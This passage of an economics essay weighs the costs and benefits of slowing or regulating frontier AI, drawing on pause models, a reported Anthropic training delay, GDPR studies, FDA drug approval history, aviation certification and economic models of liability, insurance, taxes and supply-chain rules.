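If the risk is 1% and AI would double life expectancy, a year of safety work would have to remove almost two thirds of the risk to justify the delay, which is a strong argument against waiting. If the risk is 20%, removing about an eightieth of it would be enough. People who agree about what AI could do for medicine may therefore still disagree about a pause, because they differ on how large the risk is or how much safety researchers could achieve in a year.

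There are very few published estimates of the value of a pause. Houlden (2024) gives one in *'The AI Dilemma'*, an essay that extends Jones's paper. Houlden considers an AI that brings 30% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and assumes that a six-month pause would lower the yearly risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on the other assumptions, the pause changes the total value of the future by between about −0.4% and +3.27%.

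The pause helps only when the curvature is low, and even then only if the discount rate is also low or the pause reduces risk by the larger amount. Jones's simple formula suggests why. Society would use this AI for about 80 years at a curvature of 1 but only about five years at a curvature of 2, so it would benefit from a lower yearly risk for much longer when the curvature is low.

Houlden also calculated the best length of pause, but in August 2025 reported an error in the code for that calculation. In the cases where the published table is wrong, the corrected code gives some pause as the best choice. Houlden advises against taking any of the numbers too literally. The size of the risk reduction is an assumption, and a pause achieves nothing if nobody uses the time for safety work.

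### The case against waiting

Delaying a release can lead to deaths that the technology would have prevented, though, as with delays in approving drugs, nobody could identify the people who would have lived. About 3 million Americans die each year. If AI-assisted medicine would eventually prevent one death in ten, getting it a year later would result in 300,000 more deaths, a loss of $3 trillion if each life is valued at $10 million. That is hundreds of times the $5 billion delay cost in the earlier audit example. To break even on American lives alone, the year's delay would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 0.09 percentage points, or 1 in 1,100.

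Some people who favor safety rules also take the harm from delay seriously. Amodei (2026) calls for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but he also expects AI to cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

A delay could also mean a large loss of income. Acemoglu and Lensman's example uses a lower figure of 0.6 percentage points for the amount AI adds to growth. If AI raised US growth by that much, a year's delay would leave the economy about $190 billion smaller a year later than it would otherwise have been. With the 10% growth in Jones's model, the difference would be about $2.5 trillion. The economy would also remain smaller in later years than it would have been without the delay.

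The value of a delay depends partly on what rivals do. In the two-outcome example, testing was valuable because it prevented a $50 billion loss. If a competitor is about to release an equally dangerous model untested, holding back one model may prevent almost none of that loss, and the public still bears the cost of the delay. A careful developer that waits may also lose customers and influence to a careless one.

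Some harms appear only in use, because no test group can anticipate everything that millions of people will try. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman of OpenAI, who said in a 2025 interview that the only way to address the risks properly is to "ship product and learn". They also discuss a 2024 model by the economist Joshua Gans, in which learning from use can justify faster adoption as long as people can reverse it. This is a good argument for releasing an AI model that might give bad tax advice, since its developer can correct it, but a much weaker one for releasing a model that might help someone start a pandemic.

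Supporters of a pause can reply that these costs are smaller than they look, because people could keep using existing models while the development of new frontier models was paused. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that current AI could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped, as long as companies kept building data centers. New drugs also need laboratory work and clinical trials, so a model that arrives six weeks late may delay a cure by less than six weeks.

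The problem of rivals is harder to solve without an agreement that covers them too. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, notes that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a deliberate slowdown, but it doesn't ask for the slowdown itself. Building these tools now has option value even for someone who doubts that the world will need them, because without them a slowdown may be impossible when the danger becomes clear.

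### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as people intend). WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he said no particular incident had prompted the decision. OpenAI made a similar choice in September, when it halted the rollout of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, as KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports.

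Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, because American developers are usually within a few months of one another and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. But postponing one company's training run by six weeks may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than that, because the company can continue other research in the meantime and its competitors can keep training their own models.

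If so, the delay probably costs the public little, since useful new capabilities should arrive only slightly later. At the $20 million a day assumed in the audit example, a six-week wait would cost users $840 million, but a three-day wait, for example, would cost only $60 million. A three-day wait would have to lower the probability of a $10 trillion catastrophe by about 1 in 170,000 to pay for itself.

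Besides possibly slowing progress across the industry, the delay gives Anthropic six weeks to make its own model safer and harder to steal, which could matter a great deal if that model would otherwise have caused the disaster. Investors didn't seem alarmed by the cost. The company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although they had been trading for less than two weeks and other news may have moved them.

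Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this hopelessly short. Even for six models in a row, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) welcomes Amodei's essay but says it doesn't go far enough. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. Because the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, Lifland wants it to pause AI research soon and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refuses, Lifland wants the United States to resume as slowly as it safely can. Amodei thinks a full stop is neither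 feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree about how long it will take to learn to build safe AI, which testing a single model can't settle.

The delay can still pass the test in the two-outcome example, because Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The six weeks will be more informative if the company has already decided what result would make it wait longer.

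## What has regulation done to innovation in other industries?

The earlier examples used invented figures for lost innovation, but economists have tried to measure it in industries that governments regulated long before AI. They estimate what a rule prevented by comparing innovation under the rule with a case without it, usually the years before the rule or another country. How much to trust each estimate depends mostly on how good that comparison is.

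### Phone apps after Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, gives people rights over their personal data and limits what companies may do with it. It requires companies to report data breaches within 72 hours, and some of the newer AI laws set the same deadline for reporting serious incidents. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

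*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the EU privacy law took effect, and developers then launched 47% fewer new ones.

The apps that disappeared made little difference to most people, since they accounted for only about 3% of use. The drop in new apps mattered more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, almost as much as the number of new apps overall. This suggests that developers couldn't tell in advance which apps would succeed, since otherwise the law would have discouraged mainly the weak ones.

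Janßen and colleagues then estimated the loss in consumer surplus, which is the value people get from a product beyond what they pay for it. They calculated that removing a random 47% of the apps available before the law would reduce this surplus by 32%. The loss is less than 47% because people can switch to similar apps. The estimate is for the long run, when the smaller generations of apps have replaced all the older ones. If developers can predict success slightly, as the 40% figure suggests, the loss is 17.5%. If apps are much closer substitutes than the researchers assumed, it is about 13%.

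The study's weakest part is the comparison. The GDPR also applies to foreign companies with European users, so Janßen and colleagues found no group of apps unaffected by it. In the year after it took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, but so did 38–50% of apps by developers in six distant countries, including India and Japan. This could mean that the law had worldwide effects, or that something else was removing apps everywhere.

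Kollnig and Binns (2022), in *The Cost of the GDPR for Apps?*, think Google, rather than the GDPR, caused a third of the apps in its Play Store to disappear. In December 2017 Google announced that apps would have to meet newer technical requirements, and it then began its first major removal of outdated apps. More than 116,000 apps disappeared in a single day, over a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and the total number in its store barely changed in the months around that date. Europe also brought in less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had eliminated a third of the apps.

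Developers' own accounts suggest that the law had some effect. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers and found that one in seven had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch one.

The criticism weakens the estimate of apps that disappeared more than the estimate of new apps that were never launched. Launches also fell by about half in Apple's store, which Google's clean-up can't explain. However, launches in both stores began to fall before the law took effect. Janßen and colleagues attribute this to developers anticipating the law, but a maturing app market would have produced the same pattern. The 47% may therefore include a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

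### Fewer deals and bigger suppliers

Studies of venture capital (investment in young companies) have a better comparison. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, examined 21,726 deals in Europe and the United States between July 2017 and September 2018. They used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in a group without the rule from the change in a group with it, so a boom that raised investment equally on both continents would not affect the result. After the GDPR took effect, the number of weekly deals in the EU fell by 17.6% relative to the United States, and the average deal size fell by 39.6%.

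The published version of the study covers 2014 to April 2019 and finds a larger fall in monthly deals, of 26.1%, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The fall was about 31% for companies that depended more on data and 34% for early-stage deals. Larger effects where the law mattered more are a good sign that the law was the cause. The effects were strongest in the first six months. The data end less than a year after the law took effect, so they can't show whether investment later recovered.

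A fall in European investment relative to the United States may also reflect deals moving from one to the other, rather than a fall in worldwide investment. If each region starts with 100 deals a month and the law leads investors to move ten of them from Europe to America, Europe will have 90 deals and America 110. That is a relative fall of 18%, but the worldwide total is unchanged. Jia and colleagues found similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world excluding the United States, which makes it less likely that such moves explain the entire fall.

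American investors seem to have become warier of Europe. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) found that funding rounds with American investors but no European ones fell by 19.2% in the European industries that relied most on data, relative to the comparison groups. A company that loses such an investor may lose advice and contacts as well as money.

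The GDPR also temporarily favored large suppliers. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, studied more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising. In the week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers for EU visitors fell by 15%. Websites were more likely to keep the biggest suppliers, including Google and Facebook, so market concentration rose by 17%. Both overall changes had faded by the end of 2018, although the effect lasted among advertising suppliers. A study that ended in June 2018 would have greatly exaggerated the lasting harm to competition.

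### The benefits these studies leave out

Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, reviews the wider research and finds mostly harm to companies, though no apparent effect on how much content websites provide. Far fewer studies cover consumers, mainly because the benefits of privacy are hard to measure. Gilman and Wagman (2024) likewise describe the evidence of benefits as slight and the subject as understudied. This doesn't mean the benefits are small, because researchers can count apps and deals but not the people who were spared misuse of their data.

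Janßen and colleagues attempted a rough comparison of the law's privacy benefits with the loss from missing apps. After the law, the average app asked for 1.32 sensitive permissions, such as access to a phone's location, down from 1.42. Earlier studies valued avoiding one such permission at $0.25 to $2.50 a year. For someone with 45 apps, the improvement is worth $1.13 to $11.25 a year, while the loss from missing apps is $28.74.

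That gap is less certain than it looks. The loss falls to about $16 with the 17.5% estimate. Janßen and colleagues also say they don't rely heavily on the dollar value of their estimate, because they had no good way to measure how users respond to prices. The permissions also cover only part of what the law does, leaving out better security and people's right to see or delete their data.

*Cybersecurity* (2025), by France's privacy regulator, CNIL, estimates that requiring companies to tell people about data breaches has prevented between €585 million and €1.4 billion of identity theft losses in the EU since 2018. CNIL took a 2.5–6.1% reduction in identity theft from earlier research and applied it to the cost of the crime. CNIL has an interest in finding that the law it enforces works, but the estimate covers only one provision and one type of crime.

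Some of the GDPR's hoped-for benefits may not have arrived. *Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared about a million Android apps from 2020 with a similar number from 2017. The median app contained the web addresses of 11 tracking services, up from 9. There is no sign in these figures that the GDPR reduced tracking, though tracking might have grown even faster without the law.

Much of the GDPR's apparent harm to innovation came from small companies never launching a product. The state AI laws mostly exempt such companies. But a rule that delayed a frontier model would still hurt a startup building a tutoring app on it, and the app study suggests that officials couldn't assume only weak ideas would be lost.

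Leaving out benefits would be more serious for AI, because safety rules largely protect people who don't use the model. A study of AI rules that measured only consumer surplus would count users' losses but miss most of the benefits to everyone else.

### New medicines after 1962

American drug law is a closer parallel to approval before release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a report that proposes an approval system for frontier AI, recounts the law's history. In 1937, a liquid medicine containing a poisonous antifreeze chemical killed more than 100 people. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before they could sell it. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress also required companies to show that a drug worked, and gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) 180 days instead of 60 to reject it.

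Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated how many new drugs the 1962 changes had prevented. He built a model that closely matched the number of new drugs before 1962 and used it to predict the following years. It predicted 41 new drugs a year, according to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), a page critical of the FDA. Companies introduced about 16 a year between 1963 and 1970. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from missing out on effective drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. He estimated that the net cost was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on drug purchases.

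Early studies of this kind met an "exceedingly chilly reception" from policymakers, according to a Cato Institute essay. One reason for caution is that Peltzman compared the years after the law with a prediction, not with a similar country that had no such law. If companies had already discovered the easiest drugs, the number of new drugs would have fallen anyway. The timing makes this explanation less likely, because the average dropped from 44 a year in 1959–62 to 17 in 1963–66, and discoveries seldom run out so suddenly. But thalidomide itself may have made companies and doctors more careful, even without a new law.

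The more important limit for AI is that Peltzman measured the cost of moving from a safety review to a stricter system that also required proof that drugs worked. The United States already required a safety review before that change in 1962, and Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had used it to keep thalidomide off the market. At the end of the 1950s, safety reviews took about seven months on average, and companies were introducing new drugs at a record rate. Nobody proposes making AI developers prove that a chatbot is useful before they release it, so Peltzman's estimate is of little use for predicting what a safety review alone would cost.

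More innovation is also not always better for the public. *Peltzman Revisited* examines a 2017 change that made it easier for companies to sell generic drugs, which are cheaper copies of existing ones. It finds that the added competition discourages the development of new drugs, but that consumers gain more from lower prices than they lose from reduced innovation. It also finds enormous net benefits from the accelerated approval of Covid-19 vaccines in 2020. An AI approval system could have a similar fast route for urgently needed models, such as one that could fix a software flaw that criminals were already exploiting.

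### How strict should approval be?

Drug regulators can mistakenly approve a drug that doesn't work or reject one that does. A stricter test makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, unless companies run larger trials.

Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, argue that how strict the approval standard should be depends on the disease. The usual standard gives a useless drug a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. They used data on how much harm each disease does to find the standard that would minimize the total expected harm from approving useless drugs and rejecting effective ones. In an earlier working paper, the best figure for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and has few treatments, was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5%.

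A simplified example shows why the answers differ so much. Imagine 2,000 new drugs, half of which work. Each drug goes through a trial that 80% of the working drugs would pass under the 2.5% standard and almost 99% would pass under the 27.9% standard. For a deadly disease, suppose rejecting a working drug does 10 units of harm, because patients die, and approving a useless one does 1 unit. For a mild disease that already has good treatments, suppose the reverse.

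| | 2.5% standard | 27.9% standard |
|---|---|---|
| Useless drugs approved | 25 | 279 |
| Working drugs rejected | 200 | 13 |
| Total harm, deadly disease | 2,025 units | 409 units |
| Total harm, mild disease | 450 units | 2,803 units |

The looser standard approves 254 more ineffective drugs, but also 187 more effective ones. That makes it much better for patients who would otherwise die, but much worse for patients with a mild illness.

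The same reasoning applies to AI in principle. If releasing a dangerous model does 100 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, a regulator should hold back any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. A narrow model that could do little damage should face a much looser test.

The case for loose standards in medicine depends on who takes the risk. Someone dying of pancreatic cancer may reasonably choose an unproven drug, because the person who could be harmed is also the one who could be cured. A frontier AI model can also harm people who don't use it, and its users can't accept that risk on their behalf.

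Regulators also know much less about how often AI tests are wrong than they do about drug trials. A drug trial has a defined dose, a group of patients and an outcome such as survival, so statisticians can calculate the chance that a useless drug will pass. AI testing has no agreed equivalent. Even the $1.9 million laboratory trial left it unclear whether AI helped novices with the steps of making a virus.

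### Approving AI models like aircraft

*Certified Safe* draws mainly on the example of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies each type of aircraft. The paper proposes that developers should need permission before starting any training run above a high computing threshold. While the regulator monitored the training, it and the developer would agree on requirements for release and an experiment to test each one. If the model passed, the regulator would set the conditions for its use, and the developer would have continuing safety duties.

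The report argues that AI suits this approach in some ways. Only a few models are large enough to need approval, developers all follow a similar process, and they know far more about their models than the government does. It also identifies serious obstacles. A company could use an unapproved model internally, where much of the danger may lie. Nobody yet has a complete list of the requirements a model must meet to be safe to release, or reliable experiments to test for all of them.

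A drug also stays the same after approval, while a model can change with new instructions, tools or extra training. A developer might update its model every few weeks. If each update needed a new approval, the losses from delay would recur, but if none did, the model in use would soon differ from the one the regulator approved.

AI also moves much faster than drug development. Developing a drug generally takes over ten years, so a six-month review adds about 5% to the wait, whereas a frontier model may be out of date within six months. If every developer had to wait three months, the public would still benefit from each model, but people would always be using models about three months older than they could have been. A developer that had to wait while its rivals did not would lose far more.

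Aviation is a popular example of safety rules helping an industry, since few people would fly if planes often crashed. *Certified Safe* calls the FAA's process remarkably successful and notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths between 2010 and the report's publication, despite more than ten million flights a year. In January 2025, after the report was published, a collision over Washington killed 67 people. The count of two deaths also leaves out the 346 people killed abroad in 2018 and 2019 in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified.

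Even a perfect airline safety record wouldn't show how much certification contributed. Engines and navigation have improved, and airlines have their own reasons to avoid crashes, which kill passengers and bring bad publicity. Measuring the effect of certification would require a comparison with similar airlines that flew without it. The record shows that a strict approval system and a large, successful industry can coexist, but not that approval made the industry larger.

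### Companies that stay small to avoid a rule

The best evidence on size thresholds comes from France, where labor rules become much more burdensome once a company has 50 employees. In *The impact of regulation on innovation*, Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) compared companies on either side of that line. They measured innovation by patent applications in a sample of more than 150,000 companies from 1994 to 2007, according to the technology policy think tank ITIF (2021).

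Among companies just below the threshold, the share that innovate dips. Growing demand for a company's products normally encourages innovation, but it has less effect on these companies. Suppose a company with 48 employees could invent a better product but would have to hire five people to make it. The extra costs of having 53 employees might cancel out the profit, so the company doesn't pursue the invention. A company with 20 employees could make the same invention without getting near the threshold.

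This comparison is more convincing than the before-and-after studies of apps and medicines, because a company with 48 employees is otherwise much like one with 52. But to estimate the effect on the whole economy, Aghion and colleagues had to fit a model to the data. The working-paper version implies that the rules reduce French innovation by about 5.4%, a loss to people equivalent to 2.2% of their consumption. Most of the reduction comes from companies innovating less, rather than from fewer companies starting up.

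The harm was to small improvements and didn't seem to extend to major inventions, which the researchers identified from later citations and new wording in patents. The reason, according to a Cato Institute research brief on the study, is that a company that expects to cross the 50-employee threshold anyway will aim for a big success, so that it doesn't end up only slightly above it.

Frontier developers usually aim for big successes, so the $500 million revenue threshold in the state AI laws probably discourages them less than the French rules discouraged small manufacturers. The computing threshold, however, could encourage fewer but larger jumps in capability, which may be harder to test safely than a series of small ones. A developer that expects to exceed 10²⁶ operations anyway has a reason to exceed it by a lot, because this spreads the cost of compliance over a more valuable model.

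### Measuring the effect of AI laws

Some effects of AI rules are easy to see. For example, the export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models. It is much harder to tell whether a law has changed how often developers release models or how much investors put into them.

One problem is the small number of developers. Jia and colleagues could detect a fall in investment because they had data on thousands of deals. Suppose the leading AI developers together release 20 frontier models a year. If the timing of each release were independent of the others, the yearly total would often vary by four or five by chance. If a law cut releases to 16, economists would struggle to distinguish its effect from an ordinary slow year.

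AI laws also have effects outside the places that pass them, as the GDPR did. A developer that tests its model more carefully because of California's law sells the same model in Texas, so Texas can't serve as a comparison group for measuring the law's effect.

Researchers could get around part of this problem by comparing when the same model becomes available in different places. If developers released their models in the United States in March and in Europe in May, the two-month gap would directly measure the delay. The comparison wouldn't show which law caused the delay, since a developer might be worried about the GDPR instead of the AI Act. It would also miss models that developers delayed everywhere or never built.

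Safety is even harder to measure. Suppose a rule cuts the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 0.1% to 0.098%, which was enough to justify the audits in the earlier example. Even without the rule, a catastrophe would happen only about once in 1,000 years, so no record of catastrophes could show that the rule had worked. Researchers will have to rely on smaller events, such as the incidents that developers must now report to California. But a new duty to report incidents can raise the recorded number even while the real number falls.

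## Which kind of rule buys the most safety for its cost?

Economists mostly compare AI safety rules by working out how each one would change what a company does, since they can't compare them by counting catastrophes. A government can order a precaution, make companies pay for accidents, require insurance, tax risk, subsidize safety work or make developers publish what they do.

### Lawsuits afterwards or requirements beforehand

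*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983) gives four conditions that determine whether liability works better than regulation, which sets precautions in advance: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. The article, published in a journal in 1984, predates concerns about chatbots, but its conditions apply well to AI.

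Developers know far more about their models than officials do, which favors liability. A company that expects to pay for accidents will use its knowledge to choose precautions, while an official may order the wrong ones. But officials know some things that developers don't, such as which terrorist groups are trying to make biological weapons.

Developers' limited ability to pay damages is a reason to favor regulation over liability, at least for the largest accidents. A developer can't lose more than it is worth, which is known as the judgment-proof problem.

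Developers may also escape lawsuits. A hospital may never learn which model a hacker used, especially if the hacker ran a downloaded copy. Tracing the model is easier when an AI agent breaks in from its developer's own computers, because the developer will usually have records. And if an accident costs ten million people $50 each, few of them will bother to sue.

Courts cost money mainly after something has gone wrong, while inspectors cost money every year. That is a good reason not to rely on constant inspection for an activity like driving, where there are so many people to monitor. But inspecting a handful of frontier developers would be cheap compared with holding a trial over a catastrophe.

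Shavell concluded that society should control ordinary accidents mainly through liability, and use regulation to directly constrain serious hazards to health and the environment. By that reasoning, liability suits a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, and regulation suits a model that could help someone start a pandemic. The same model may do both, so its developer should probably be subject to both liability and regulation.

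### Why the two work better together

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, made this argument mathematically. Under liability, a company chooses the spending on precautions, x, that minimizes

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the probability of an accident when the company spends x on safety, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is the value of the company's assets. Society would be best off if the company minimized x + p(x) × h, the sum of safety spending and expected harm. The company therefore spends too little if victims might not sue or if the harm exceeds its assets.

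In Shavell's model, regulators can't tell how much harm each company might do, so they set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer companies and too lax for the more dangerous ones.

Suppose a startup could cause an accident costing $1 billion but owns only $40 million, and a large developer could cause one costing $49 billion and owns $36 billion. For either company, spending $10 million on precautions brings the probability of an accident to 1%, and each doubling of the spending halves it. Victims always sue. (Shavell gives every company the same assets, but letting them differ makes the effect easier to see.)

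| Rule | Startup spends | Large developer spends | Total spending plus expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | $2 million | $60 million | $194 million |
| The best single standard alone | $50 million | $50 million | $200 million |
| Liability and a $10 million standard | $10 million | $60 million | $162 million |
| Best possible | $10 million | $70 million | $160 million |

With liability in place, the standard can be much lower, because it only has to constrain the startup. The large developer does more than the standard requires because it has $36 billion to lose.

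Combining the standard with liability has no advantage if liability is too weak. If victims sued only a quarter of the time, the large developer would spend $30 million under liability, and the best policy would be the $50 million standard alone for both developers. Liability may be similarly weak for frontier AI catastrophes that would bankrupt any developer many times over.

### Insurance, and other ways to buy the same precaution

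Mandatory insurance is an attempt to make liability work despite the judgment-proof problem. In the earlier example, a developer worth $20 billion turned down a $500 million program that would have cut the risk of a $100 billion accident from 2% to 1%, because the reduction in risk was worth only $200 million to its owners.

If the law made the developer buy insurance for the other $80 billion, a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout would be $1.6 billion without the program and $800 million with it. The owners would then gain $1 billion from the program, including the $800 million they save on the premium, so they would run it. With only $30 billion of cover, they would break even.

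This works only if the insurer can tell how much safer the program makes the model. If it charges every developer the same premium, insurance gives the owners no extra reason to run the program. If the policy also covers the developer's own $20 billion, it removes the reason they already had, a problem economists call moral hazard. Car insurers can deal with it because they have records of millions of crashes, but no insurer has records of AI catastrophes.

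Insurers can also go bankrupt. The $10 trillion catastrophe in the audit example would cost about a third of America's yearly output, and an insurer would have as little incentive as an uninsured developer to worry about losses that large. If no insurer would sell the required cover, the requirement would amount to a ban. Mandatory insurance therefore looks most useful for accidents that are too big for a small developer to pay for but not too big for an insurer.

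To work, the other kinds of rule would have to give the owners another $300 million of incentive to run the $500 million program.

| Rule | What it does for the owners | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Liability alone | Leaves them $300 million short | Victims can trace the harm and sue |
| Insurance for $80 billion | Cuts their premium by $800 million if they run the program | Insurers can judge the program |
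| A tax of $800 million for each percentage point of risk | Cuts their tax by $800 million if they run it | Officials can measure the risk |
| A subsidy | Pays them at least $300 million to run it | Officials can check that they wouldn't have run it anyway |
| Disclosure | Helps only if the program wins them $300 million of business | Customers understand the reports and care |
| A minimum requirement | Gives them no choice | Officials know that the program works |

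The program costs $500 million under any of these rules. A subsidy shifts part of that cost to taxpayers. This is generous to a company that created the risk, but it may be the only way to get safety work from a developer that would otherwise leave the market.

Disclosure costs the least, but by itself it probably also reduces catastrophic risk the least, because few customers choose a product for its precautions against catastrophe. It can still make the other rules work better, since published test results and incident reports help victims prove their case, insurers set premiums and officials decide what to require.

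### Should the government set a price or a minimum?

A tax sets a price on risk and lets developers decide how much safety to provide, while a requirement fixes the amount. If officials knew exactly what safety cost, they could get the same result either way. Martin Weitzman, who later proved the dismal theorem about catastrophes, worked out which is better when they don't. The result in Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities*, from 1974, is

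advantage of a price = σ² × (C″ + B″) / (2 × C″²)

Here σ² measures how wrong officials may be about the cost of an extra unit of safety. C″ is how fast that cost rises as a developer does more. B″ is how fast the benefit of an extra unit changes, and it is negative because the first units usually do the most good. A price is therefore better than a requirement if the cost of an extra unit rises faster than its benefit falls, and worse if it rises more slowly.

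Suppose officials want a developer to devote 10% of its computing to safety. At that level, they expect one more percentage point to cost $100 million and prevent $100 million of expected harm. Each further point costs $10 million more than the last. But the developer's true cost per point is equally likely to be $20 million higher or $20 million lower than officials think.

If officials require 10%, the developer reaches 10%. If they instead charge the developer $100 million for every percentage point below some high target, it stops at 8% when its costs are high and at 12% when they are low.

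| Benefit of each further point of safety | Tax compared with requirement |
|---|---|
| Falls slowly, by $2 million a point | $16 million better |
| Falls quickly, by $40 million a point | $60 million worse |

The tax is useful when the benefit falls slowly, because it lets the developer do less when safety is expensive and more when it is cheap. But if the benefit falls quickly, stopping at 8% is a serious mistake, because the next point would have prevented about $180 million of harm. Weitzman's example is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. A government that only offered a price for flights might get too few, which would be a disaster, or more than it could use.

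The formula favors requirements over a tax when the benefit of each extra point of safety changes steeply, however large the possible catastrophe. Suppose every extra point of computing spent on safety cut the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Each point would be worth the same $100 million, so a tax would be the better choice. The benefit changes steeply when there is a threshold, such as the level of computer security just good enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model. Nobody has measured whether the benefits of safety in frontier AI are closer to the constant case or the threshold case.

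Other parts of Weitzman's analysis do favor requirements here. A price performs worse if safety tends to be most expensive when it is most valuable, because companies cut back on safety when it is expensive. This seems likely for AI, since the most capable models may be both the hardest to make safe and the most dangerous. Prices also do better with many producers whose costs differ independently, because the producers with the lowest costs then provide more of the safety. This advantage is smaller in frontier AI, where a few developers use similar technology.

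Measurement may matter more than any of this. Weitzman notes that officials would struggle to record how much pollution seeps from an open-pit mine, but can easily check whether the mine has installed the right equipment. Likewise, an official can check whether a developer ran a test or secured its model weights, but cannot measure the yearly probability of catastrophe. The sector taxes in Acemoglu and Lensman's model of adoption face the same measurement problem. A government could tax something it can measure, such as computing, but then a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one.

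### Who in the supply chain should have the duty?

Many AI products pass through two companies. A general developer makes a model such as GPT or Claude, and a specialist adapts it, for instance to summarize doctors' notes. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show how regulating the specialist can make the product less safe, even though the specialist knows how doctors will use it.

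In their model, the general developer moves first and chooses how much safety to build in. The specialist then adds more, and the two share the revenue. In the simplest version, converted into dollars, each point of safety in the finished product brings in $1 million, which the companies split equally. Adding x points costs a company (x²/100) million dollars, so each point costs more than the last.

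Without any rule, each company adds points of safety until the next one would cost more than the company's half-million-dollar share of the revenue from that point. Both stop at 25, so the product has 50 points of safety. Each company earns $25 million minus $6.25 million in costs, or $18.75 million.

Now the government requires the specialist's product, which already has 50 safety points, to have at least 40. The general developer realizes that if it does no safety work, the specialist will have to supply all 40 points. The developer would lose $5 million because the product is less safe, but save the $6.25 million it was spending on safety. It therefore stops its safety work, and the finished product drops from 50 points to 40.

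This strategy works only because the rule guarantees that someone else will do the work. Without the rule, if the developer added nothing, the specialist would still add only its usual 25 points, and the developer's profit would fall to $12.5 million.

The table shows what happens under several requirements, using the same assumptions.

| Requirement | Final safety | General developer earns | Specialist earns |
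|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| 40 points, specialist only | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| 100 points, specialist only | 100 | $41.4 million | $0 |
| 50 points, general developer only | 75 | $12.5 million | $31.25 million |
| 50 points from the general developer and 100 in the final product | 100 | $25 million | $25 million |

In this example, if the minimum applies only to the specialist, setting it anywhere between 37.5 and 50 points lowers safety, and setting it below 37.5 changes nothing. A strong requirement on the specialist alone raises safety, but the general developer contributes just enough to keep the specialist in business and takes all the profit.

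Requirements on both companies double the safety of the product and leave both richer than they were without a rule. Promises alone could not have achieved this, because once the general developer had added its 50 points, the specialist could add 25 instead of 50 and earn $31.25 million instead of $25 million. The developer would expect this and not add its 50 points. The law makes both promises credible, which may be one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation. But if the requirements rose above 100 points for the developer and 200 for the product, both companies would lose money and nobody would make the product.

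Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak requirement on the specialist lowers safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. This holds even if the companies negotiate the split after learning of the rule. In one example, the companies choose the split that maximizes their combined profit under a minimum of 49 points. In the dollar version, the general developer takes 88% of the revenue and makes a $37 million profit, while the specialist makes no profit.

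In a later version of the paper, Laufer and colleagues let the companies invest in performance as well as safety. A weak requirement can still backfire if the companies would have invested in both without a rule. If customers paid only for performance, the companies would not have invested in safety, so a weak rule could not reduce it. The model therefore implies less about catastrophic risk, because customers reward precautions against it so little. For example, a developer that blocks help with biological weapons mainly to protect its reputation would gain little by leaving that work to a company that makes software for doctors.

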